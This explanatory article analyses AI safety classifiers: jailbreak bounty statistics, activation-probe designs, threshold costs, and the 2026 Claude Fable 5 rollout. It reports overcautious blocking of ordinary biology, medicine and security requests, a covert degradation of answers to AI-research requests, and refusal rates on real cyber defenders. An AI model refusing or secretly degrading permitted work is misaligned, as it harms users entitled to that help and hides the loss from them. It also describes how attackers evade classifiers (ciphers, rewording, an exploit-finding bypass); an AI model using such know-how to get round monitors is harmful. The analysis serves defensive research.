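The final system has the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability. The intervals in the table treat the number of vulnerabilities as a Poisson count, the standard model for rare events when every attempt has the same small, independent chance of success. One observed vulnerability is compatible with an expected number between 0.03 and 5.6 in 198,000 attempts, or 0.1 to 28 per million. For the older system, 13 vulnerabilities are compatible with an expected number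 between 6.9 and 22.2, or 10 to 32 per million.

The two intervals overlap over most of their range, but the systems could still differ, so a direct comparison is more informative. The two systems together had 14 vulnerabilities in 893,000 attempts, and 22% of the attempts were on the final system. If both were equally hard to break, there would be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 in the final system, so luck could explain the difference.

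The evidence is stronger when the three new designs are pooled. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. If the old and new designs were equally robust, a difference at least this favourable to the new ones would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. The counts are therefore some evidence that reading the question and answer together helps, but almost no evidence about which of the three new designs is the most robust.

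The real uncertainty is larger, because people learn from each other and from their own failures, so their attempts are not independent. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and averaged one attempt every 32 seconds, so many attempts were probably small variations on the same idea. Someone who is making progress is also more likely to succeed on the thousandth attempt than on the first, and one discovery can lead to several more. If one person had found six of the 13 vulnerabilities with variants of a single trick, the 13 would amount to eight separate discoveries. The number of skilled people and the number of distinct ideas matter more than the number of attempts, but the paper reports neither.

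Anthropic also changed the contest rules for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants sample questions with their grading checklists, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably made serious attacks easier to find or more worthwhile. But participants also no longer paid for usage, which may have encouraged quick, careless attempts that lower the rate per attempt. Anthropic paid less than before for attacks that answered only some of the questions, so participants may have reported fewer of them.

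The count of attempts depends partly on the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues counted only attempts by users who had more than 5% of their prompts refused, in order to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. This would also exclude an attacker whose prompts almost all got through.

Time to discovery, their other measure of robustness, has similar problems. The final system had the longest minimum time of the four systems, 30 hours, but that figure is the participant's own estimate. The shortest of 13 discovery times will also usually be shorter than a single discovery time, even if both systems are equally hard to break. The average discovery time for the two-stage system was 33 hours, and the only attack that got answers to every question on the single exchange classifier took 100 hours.

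The bounty programme missed some universal jailbreaks. Participants made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system without finding one, and no participant's attack produced answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants made about a third as many attempts on the final system, so their failure to find a universal jailbreak there is weak evidence that none exists.

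## Activation probes and smoothing across tokens (2025 and 2026)

The activation probe that screens all traffic in Anthropic's 2026 system is far simpler than the classifier it replaced. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies every number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

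Here *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *W* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and *z*ₜ is the logit. This is logistic regression, as in the spam filters, with activations in place of words. The change matters for rare inputs because a word that never occurs in the safety data can still produce activations similar to those seen in that data, if the protected model has learned what the word means.

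Probes add very little computation because the protected model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues earlier found, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model.

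### One spike, one blocked answer

Like the 2025 output classifier, the probe gives a new score at every token, and the system acts on the first score above the threshold. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold by chance, a harmless 600-token answer has about a 0.6% chance of triggering the system. That is six times the 0.1% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed in their probe experiments.

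They reduced this risk with logit smoothing. During training, the probe's score at each token is the mean of the last 16 logits:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

A passage now scores high only if the logits stay high over several tokens, which Cunningham and colleagues expect of genuinely harmful content.

In deployment they use a running average instead, which moves a fraction *γ* of the way towards each new logit:

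*ẑ*ₜ = *γ* × *z*ₜ + (1 − *γ*) × *ẑ*ₜ₋₁

The running average is used for convenience, since it needs only one stored number per conversation, while a window needs the last 16 logits. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tested similar probes with *γ* set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and detection got worse with each increase. At 0.1, the running average has roughly the memory of a 19-token window.

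The table applies both averages to three invented passages. Every token before each passage scores −2, and the system flags anything above 0.

| Passage | Mean of last 16 logits | Running average, *γ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen tokens at −2, then one harmless token at +12 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| Sixteen harmful tokens at +2 | +2.0 | +1.3 |
| Twelve tokens at −2, then four harmful tokens at +4 | −0.5 | +0.1 |

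Without averaging, the system would flag all three passages. Raising the threshold would not help, because the harmless token scores higher than any of the harmful ones. The window avoids the false alarm on the harmless spike and still catches the long harmful passage, but it misses the four harmful tokens. The running average barely catches those four, because it gives the newest token a weight of 0.1 instead of the window's 0.0625. It would miss three such tokens.

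How much smoothing weakens detection depends on how long the harmful part of a text usually is. Detailed instructions for making a weapon run to hundreds of tokens, so averaging over 16 loses little of the signal. A threat or a slur may take only four tokens, so the same averaging loses more. He et al. found that probes designed for streams were weaker on a general set of high-stakes conversations, with a mean length of about 300 tokens, than on conversations about weapons, with a mean length of about 3,000. They attribute this to both the shorter texts and the looser definition of "high stakes", but their experiment cannot separate the two.

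### Training on labels for whole conversations

Each training label covers an entire exchange, but the probe has to classify the exchange while the model is still writing. Suppose two exchanges have the same harmless opening and only one of them turns harmful. An ordinary training loss counts every token equally, so it pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening. A probe that gave this probability at the start of every conversation would be of little use.

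Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position by how harmful the probe currently thinks it is:

loss = Σ *w*ₜ × error at token *t*

*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ / *τ*) / Σ exp(*z̄*ₛ / *τ*)

The second sum runs over all positions *s* in the exchange. The constant *τ* sets how sharply the weights concentrate on the highest scores, and they used *τ* = 1. A position that scores −4 then gets about 1/1,100 of the weight of one that scores +3. In a harmful exchange, the probe can rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, provided it detects the harm later. In a harmless exchange, the most suspicious passage gets most of the weight, which suits a system where a single flag ends the answer. Weighting positions by the absolute value of the logit would penalise the probe for confidently rating the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless.

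The argument assumes that harmful answers usually start harmlessly. *Kelp* (2025), which proposes another streaming detector, supports this assumption. A language model marked the first harmful word in each harmful response, and that word was among the first ten in only 1.25% of the responses.

To address the same problem, the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers were trained with a loss on the highest probability so far, which was phased in gradually. Cunningham and colleagues tried that loss on the probe, both phased in and applied from the start, but the softmax-weighted loss did better than either version.

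### What each change added

Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on Claude Sonnet 4 with and without smoothing and weighting to see how much each mattered, then ran them on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The probe with neither let the most attacks through. Adding either one reduced that number, and the probe with both let the fewest through.

Performance improved as the smoothing window grew from one token to about 16, then declined with longer windows. This would be expected if short windows leave too many spikes and long ones dilute the evidence.

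The best probe used activations from every layer, and about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it. Probes that used fewer layers did worse. The best probe beat the smaller of two separate classifiers and nearly matched the larger, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the available exchanges did not improve it, so its remaining errors probably do not come from a shortage of similar examples. Replacing labels of 0 and 1 with probabilities from a larger classifier did not help much either. Using these probabilities resembles label smoothing, except that the target depends on the example.

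The test has several limits:

- The attacks were a fixed set. Their writers had been trying to defeat other classifiers and could not adapt to the probe.
- The team set every threshold to give a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. At that threshold, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.
- The team cut exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the results do not cover longer ones.
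- An attack counted as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after harmful text had appeared. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate how many attacks succeed.

They also chose the window size and the loss using results on these same attacks, so the best settings may look slightly better than they are.

### Sensitive words in harmless conversations

The extra flags on scientific requests are consistent with a weakness that He and colleagues, a team that includes Anthropic researchers, examined more closely. A probe trained with smoothing and weighting still reacted to isolated terms, even though Anthropic's training data contained many harmless conversations about biology. For example, it wrongly flagged a novelist who wanted names for fictional diseases and suggested "Neo-Ebola". He and colleagues attribute this sensitivity partly to the softmax-weighted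 loss, which lets a few high-scoring token positions dominate training.

Their alternative replaces the weights with the mean of the eight highest window scores. It also adds a penalty when window scores vary widely within a harmless exchange, which discourages isolated peaks. The table shows the effect for probes on Llama 3.1 8B. Recall is averaged over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, with the rates on a logarithmic scale so that low rates count as much as high ones.

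| Training method | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted loss | 65.4% | 78.9% |
| Mean of the top eight windows | 78.8% | 81.0% |
| The same, with the penalty on harmless exchanges | 82.2% | 81.7% |

The gain is large in biology, but in chemistry it is about the size of the variation between training runs. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges as well cancelled some of the benefit, since a harmful exchange may really have separate peaks, such as a request and a later follow-up.

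He and colleagues attribute the improvement to a verdict now requiring high scores in several windows. But each token falls in 16 overlapping windows, so one spike can raise the scores of all eight top windows. The new rule therefore does not require eight separate pieces of evidence. The penalty discourages spikes more directly, but most of the gain in biology came before they added it.

The new method reduced the reliance on keywords but did not eliminate it. He and colleagues wrote 448 plainly innocent prompts around 64 alarming biological terms, using settings such as crossword clues and typing corrections. Every probe and a fine-tuned language model were worse at separating harmful from harmless text with these prompts, so the weakness is not limited to probes. The improved probe still wrongly flagged players who wanted advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. It also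 did worse on long expert conversations, where averaging cannot remove the errors because alarming terms recur throughout.

### Why a probe and a classifier work well together

Cunningham and colleagues got better results by averaging the probe's logit with that of a separate classifier. The benefit depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each score is off by a random error of typical size *s*, and the errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The error of the average then has a typical size of

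*s* × √((1 + *ρ*) / 2)

With a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the error by only about 3%. With a correlation of 0.3, it reduces the error by 19%.

The correlations fit this account. On the red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than the two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Together, the probe and the Haiku-based classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone. They also outperformed the pair of separate classifiers, which costs more to run. The team tuned each pair's weights on the test attacks, which favours all the combinations somewhat. Equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, so tuning probably explains little of that pair's advantage.

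The deployed system gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. If the probe scores an exchange at +3 and the classifier scores it at −1, the combined score is +1.2, so a high probe score can outweigh a negative classifier score. An attacker would have to lower both scores, or keep the probe's score low enough that the system never runs the classifier. The low correlation was measured on attacks that people wrote without the combination in mind, and it may not hold for attacks aimed at both.

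A separate classifier that cannot decode a cipher cannot judge the message, as with the guard models that missed every enciphered request. A probe can still work if the protected model can decode the cipher, which is also when the request becomes dangerous. He and colleagues enciphered harmful and harmless messages in five ways and measured the probes' AUROC, the probability that a random harmful example outscores a random harmless one (50% is chance). The probes scored between 57% and 67% when Llama could not read the ciphers. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama to read each cipher, the unchanged probes scored between 96% and 99%.

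### Trained on short prompts, tested on long ones

A probe can still fail on inputs that differ from its training data, even when the model it protects can process them correctly. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this while building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their probes classify the prompt before Gemini answers. The team trained them on 3,175 examples, nearly all short, then tested them on prompts that combined a request with large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

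A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the long attacks because harmless tokens diluted the harmful ones, as in the 16-token window but far more severely. If 50 harmful tokens score +4 and 900,000 harmless ones score −2, the harmful tokens raise the mean by only 0.0003. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88% of them.

Using the highest score instead of the mean avoids dilution but lets any single token cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in ten million scored above the threshold, about 9% of 900,000-token prompts would contain such a token. The team's MultiMax probe takes the highest-scoring token under each of several sets of weights and adds up the results. It missed 0.4% of long attacks and flagged 8% of long harmless prompts, while a version with more sets of weights flagged 82% of those harmless prompts.

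A short window was again the best compromise. The rolling attention probe computes a weighted average within each ten-token window and takes the highest of these averages. The table compares it with the other designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the team instructed to act as a classifier.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error, all tests |
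|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 27.6% | 2.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
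| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

In the last column, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues chose this weighting because real attacks are rare.

Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe without changing its design, but it made training 22 times as expensive. A prompt can contain a million tokens, and their activations do not all fit in the training hardware's memory. The rolling probe came close to the same error when trained only on short prompts.

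AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones, tried about 2,500 probe designs. Like MultiMax, its best designs took the highest score over tokens. The search used errors on some long prompts as feedback, so its result is weaker evidence that a probe developed without long inputs can handle them. The differences between AlphaEvolve's probe and the rolling probe were well within the range expected by chance.

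The choice of probe design affected error much more than the random seed used in training. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe with 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on separate validation prompts. This typically lowered the weighted error by 0.3 percentage points compared with the median seed, while the gap between the linear mean probe and the best design was 3.9 points. But no design was best in every setting. On ordinary classification datasets, where test texts resemble training texts, the plain attention probe did slightly better than the rolling one.

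New designs helped much less with disguised attacks, where a language model had rewritten each request as part of a story. The rolling probe missed 42% of them. The probe in the table that missed the fewest, 14%, also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts that the rolling probe was least certain about lowered the weighted error below that of either classifier alone. The margins of error were wide, and this combination did not solve the problem of adaptive attacks.

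### Attack types missing from training

Later work tested probes under a broader change, where the training data lacks a whole type of attack. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used 13 public collections of jailbreaks, injected instructions and harmless chat. They left out one collection at a time, trained a probe on the rest and tested it on the missing one. In earlier work they cite, malicious-prompt classifiers scored 8 to 16 AUROC points lower on this kind of test than in ordinary cross-validation.

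They tried to narrow the gap by prompting the protected model to classify the user's message before the probe read its activations. They added a short classification instruction after the message, read the activations at the end of the instruction, and then removed the instruction so that it didn't change the model's answer. The table shows the change in AUROC for a linear probe, averaged over nine collections that contained attacks.

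| Text added after the message | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| An instruction to classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| An instruction to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking for a meaningless choice between A and B worked about as well as naming the real categories, so the improvement does not depend on alarming words in the instruction. David and Fomin suggest that being asked to classify makes the model represent different kinds of attack more similarly, though they do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness. Naming the real categories did help when the false positive rate was held at 1%, a more likely setting for a deployed probe.

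The gains were largest where the probe had performed worst. On Llama, the instruction to classify raised the AUROC on two collections from about 80% to about 90%, but barely changed it on collections where it was already near the maximum. Qwen's probe was already close to 95%, so it had little room to improve. The method also helped probes that combine scores from many tokens, including attention and MultiMax probes, but the best wording varied with the probe's design.

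David and Fomin ranked the attacks in every collection against the same pool of harmless prompts. Their main measure therefore shows how well a probe handles new attacks, but not how often it would flag new kinds of harmless text.

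## What false positives cost and how thresholds are set (2026)

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many harmless requests are worth blocking to stop one harmful one. Researchers often fix a false positive rate in advance and compare classifiers at that rate, as Anthropic's team did when it held its probes to a refusal rate of 0.1%. This makes the comparison fair but doesn't settle whether the rate should be 0.1% or 5%, which depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately strict classifiers and spent the following months loosening most of them, which provides evidence about the harm from both kinds of error.

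### Deriving a threshold from the costs of errors

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *C*₁ the cost of a false positive and *C*₂ the cost of a miss. Flagging the request has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*₁, and letting it through has an expected cost of *p* × *C*₂. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* × *C*₂ > (1 − *p*) × *C*₁

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold for flagging a request is a 1% chance that it is harmful. About 99 in 100 requests just above that threshold are harmless, but the system still flags them. It can therefore block many harmless requests while working as its operator intended.

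*C*₁ and *C*₂ both vary from one request to the next. *C*₂ is the harm that would follow from answering a particular request, so it is close to zero for a school biology question, even though biological weapons could do great harm. *C*₁ is higher for an engineer whose network is under attack than for a student with an essay due next week. An operator who uses one threshold for everybody has to average over these differences.

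### Why a weaker answer justifies more flags

A refusal leaves a harmless user without an answer. If the system instead passes the request to a less capable model, the user still gets an answer, and *C*₁ falls. Suppose a refusal costs 1, a weaker answer costs 0.1 and a miss costs 99. Switching from refusals to weaker answers lowers the threshold from 1% to about 0.1%, so the system should flag requests it would previously have let through.

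This assumes that flagging a harmful request prevents all of the harm, but the weaker model may give an attacker some help too. If its answer to a harmful request does harm worth *C*₃, the threshold becomes

*C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂ − *C*₃)

The threshold in the example is 0.2% when the weaker model does half as much harm as the stronger one. It rises to 50% when the weaker model does nearly as much harm, so that *C*₂ − *C*₃ is only 0.1, because diverting the request then prevents little harm.

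Fallback therefore works best where the stronger model would help attackers much more than the weaker one would, and the weaker one is still good enough for everyone else. These conditions tend to conflict in professional biology or security work, because the skills attackers would gain from the stronger model are often the ones researchers and defenders need.

### Correcting scores for the base rate

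The rule needs a real probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. Developers often train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, so the scores describe traffic in which half of all requests are harmful. To apply them to other traffic, an operator can rescale the odds:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds of harm in traffic / odds of harm in training)

A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If one prompt in 6,000 is harmful, roughly the rate of hateful threats in OpenAI's 2022 sample, the odds of harm in traffic are 1 to 5,999. Multiplying the two gives corrected odds of 99 / 5,999, or 0.0165, which is a probability of about 1.6%.

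| Score from balanced training | One in 6,000 harmful | One in 100 harmful | Half harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.007% | 0.4% | 30% |
| 0.90 | 0.15% | 8% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 1.6% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.999 | 14% | 91% | 99.9% |

The correction adds the same constant to every log-odds (−8.7 for one in 6,000), so it is equivalent to moving the threshold. An operator who wants to flag everything above a true probability of 1% can either correct all the scores or leave them uncorrected and set the threshold at 0.984. Applying a 1% threshold to the uncorrected scores would flag almost anything faintly suspicious.

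The correction does not change how the classifier ranks requests, so it cannot single out a harmful request that is ranked low. A threshold low enough to catch a harmful request that scores 0.30 also flags every harmless request that scores higher. Changing the ranking requires a better classifier or more information about the request.

The correction also assumes that harmful and harmless texts in traffic resemble those in the training data. Safety datasets often contain many harmless prompts chosen because they look alarming. Such prompts are rarer in ordinary traffic, so the corrected probability that an alarming prompt is harmful will tend to be too low. An operator can check the corrected probabilities by having people label a random sample of real requests within a narrow band of scores.

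The correction fails against a determined attacker for two reasons. Nearly everything that person sends may be part of an attack, so the last column of the table describes their traffic better than the first. They also reword a request until it scores low, which makes a low score much weaker evidence of innocence than the same score on ordinary text. An operator could assume a higher base rate for accounts with several earlier flags, but biologists and security engineers collect flags through ordinary work and would face an increasingly strict threshold.

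### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 but has stricter safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, classifiers screened requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. The biology classifier was so broad that Fable diverted most biology and chemistry requests. Anthropic said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, that they would catch some harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

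That figure counts sessions, and a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and each request triggered independently, a 5% session rate would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. The average also doesn't show which users are affected. If 4% of sessions were about biology or security and all of them triggered, along with 1% of the rest, the overall rate would still be just under 5%.

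Not every trigger is a false positive, since some come from real attacks and others from dual-use requests, which could serve good or harmful ends and which Anthropic intends to block. A virologist whose legitimate question is blocked would call that a false positive, while Anthropic would count it as a correct block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, so a company can lower its false positive rate by improving the classifier or by redefining what it should block.

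Complaints began within hours. Bai (2026), in *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi*, reports that Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team found that Fable refused anything remotely related to security, even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security researcher, suspected that it was reacting to keywords. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, the day after launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8, though Fable soon answered it normally. The cost rule cannot justify that switch, since the answer is in school textbooks.

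Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a harmless message might trigger a block because the checks cover everything the model reads, including its memory of earlier conversations, files, web search results and data from connected services. A user can therefore trigger a block with text that somebody else wrote. Some observers suspected that the system also judged users by their past conversations, but Anthropic's explanation is simpler.

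### A restriction that users could not see

Anthropic also restricted help with developing frontier language models, at first without telling users. The system made Fable's answers worse when a request seemed to serve that purpose. Bai reports Anthropic's estimate that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers objected strongly, partly because they could no longer tell whether a poor answer came from the model or the restriction.

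Anthropic reversed the decision within two days and began sending these requests visibly to Opus 4.8. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas a hidden one can target requests more narrowly and cause very few false positives. The experiments with test messages to spam filters showed that feedback does help attackers. But users who don't know about a restriction cannot report its mistakes, which makes a claim of few false positives hard to check. A hidden false positive also harms the user more, because they may rely on an answer that the system has made worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

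### What the fall on GPQA Diamond measures

An independent test appeared to show that the safeguards nearly halved Fable 5's scientific ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that the testing company Vals AI used two methods to score the model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% by one method and 55.56% by the other, and the lower score moved it from second place to 94th.

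The scores differ because Vals AI treated the blocked questions in two ways. For the higher score, it sent them to Opus 4.8 and counted Opus's answers. For the lower one, it counted every refusal as wrong. If both scores come from the same set of refusals, Opus correctly answered 37.6% of all questions, so the classifiers blocked at least that many. They blocked at most 44.4%, because Fable itself answered 55.56% correctly. The drop therefore measures how often the classifiers intervened on expert science, a problem that Anthropic's 2025 classifiers already had with expert chemistry. Across Vals AI's whole index, the choice of method changed the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

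Each score reflects a different user's experience. Anthropic's own apps switch to Opus automatically unless the user turns this off. Developers who connect their software directly to Fable get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback, so a false positive is worse for them.

Fallback reduces performance only slightly on exam questions, because Opus 4.8 is good at them too, but it reduces performance more on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work with checkable results, the pass rate was 22.8% when Fable worked alone and 17.6% when the safeguards switched a task to Opus. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect differences in difficulty.

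Comparing Fable with Mythos avoids that problem because they are the same model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, with Opus 4.8 completing the tasks that the cybersecurity classifiers blocked. The safeguards lowered the score by about five points. For version 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on a test of scientific work. Because the tests differ, the smaller gap is not evidence of progress.

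### The argument over the safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to flag requests it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Fable's margin was much larger than in any previous launch. In terms of the cost rule, Anthropic chose a very low threshold because it judged *C*₂ to be very high.

Anthropic gives its fullest defence in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give a malicious user significant help that was unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic also cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. People working for such programmes know how to present a dangerous task as ordinary research, and legitimate research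 can itself resemble dangerous work. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

Blocking a margin of harmless requests can also protect against weak jailbreaks. If a jailbreak makes requests look only slightly safer than they are, most of those that get through will be harmless ones from the margin. An attacker needs a much stronger jailbreak to get dangerous requests through. The simple cost rule misses this benefit because it considers each request separately.

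Anthropic also argues that building better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months, making people in every other field wait for the biologists' problem to be solved. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls the safeguards overeager but notes that Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms as before. A biologist whose requests were diverted therefore lost little compared with no release at all.

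Critics answer that the losses occur in the fields where AI could help most. Anthropic believes that AI's best opportunity is in biology and medicine, yet it advised against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development. Delaying a treatment can lead to deaths, so *C*₁ in this field includes more than annoyance. Others object to unequal access. In Bai's report, Jeremy Howard of the non-profit Fast AI warns of a widening power gap between a laboratory's own researchers and everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argues that concentrating these capabilities slows science and does more harm than good.

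The argument for a wide margin is strongest for advanced biology, where missing a harmful request could be catastrophic and Anthropic judged the fallback model much less useful to an attacker. It is weaker for routine programming, the area affected by the next change to Fable's safeguards, because other models can often do the same work.

### From stricter classifiers to narrower ones

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The method led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. After government approval on 26 June, it restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, but Fable 5 stayed unavailable until 1 July.

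Fable returned with a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. It also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no rate. By Anthropic's own tests, the classifier prevented little direct harm, because less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. In the cost rule, *C*₂ − *C*₃ is therefore close to zero. The episode suggests that a developer's cost of a miss can include losing permission to offer the model, even when the miss itself is minor.

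Later revisions mostly reduced the number of blocks.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches | Classifiers trigger in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged, no rate given |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in testing |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |
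| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

For the August change, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's written rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Unlike moving a threshold, retraining can improve how the classifier ranks requests. Fable became more useful for everyday health questions, biology lessons and clinical work. It still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, but now sent them to the newer Opus 5.

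In August, Anthropic described the 85% reduction as a fall in all biology-related fallbacks, but its September announcement applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second measure doesn't cover researchers' requests, which Fable still diverts. A relative fall also doesn't show how many requests are still diverted. If the old classifier had diverted 90% of elementary questions, an 85% cut would leave 13.5% diverted.

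Part of September's 60% reduction in blocks came from a policy change. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards had blocked, but it still may not write exploits or search compiled programs for flaws. Anthropic considers searching compiled programs more typical of attackers, who often lack the source code. If the comparison was with the stricter July classifier, some of the reduction may also have reversed July's increase. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 still blocks more defensive coding than Opus 5. Its safeguards held up about as well as Fable 5's against an automated attacker, so reducing blocks did not obviously make them less robust.

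The November figure is the least clear. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes it as a 55% fall in blocks, while Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes it as a fall in unnecessary blocks during early testing. The September and November reductions cannot simply be multiplied to conclude that only 18% of the original blocks remain, because the September figure covers one product and one kind of classifier.

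### Defenders who write like attackers

Security work shows why better wording rules may not be enough. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes a study by the AI company Scale of 2,390 real requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request therefore came from a legitimate defender. The study measured refusals by language models rather than by separate classifiers, so its rates do not apply directly to a system like Fable's.

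The models refused 12.2% of the requests outright. They refused far more in some kinds of work:

| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Requests containing words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", were 2.72 times as likely to be refused as requests without them. This resembles the trigger-word problem in prompt-attack detectors. But the requests with these words may also have been riskier, so the ratio does not isolate the effect of vocabulary. The data also contain no attackers, so they cannot show how much harm the same refusals would prevent.

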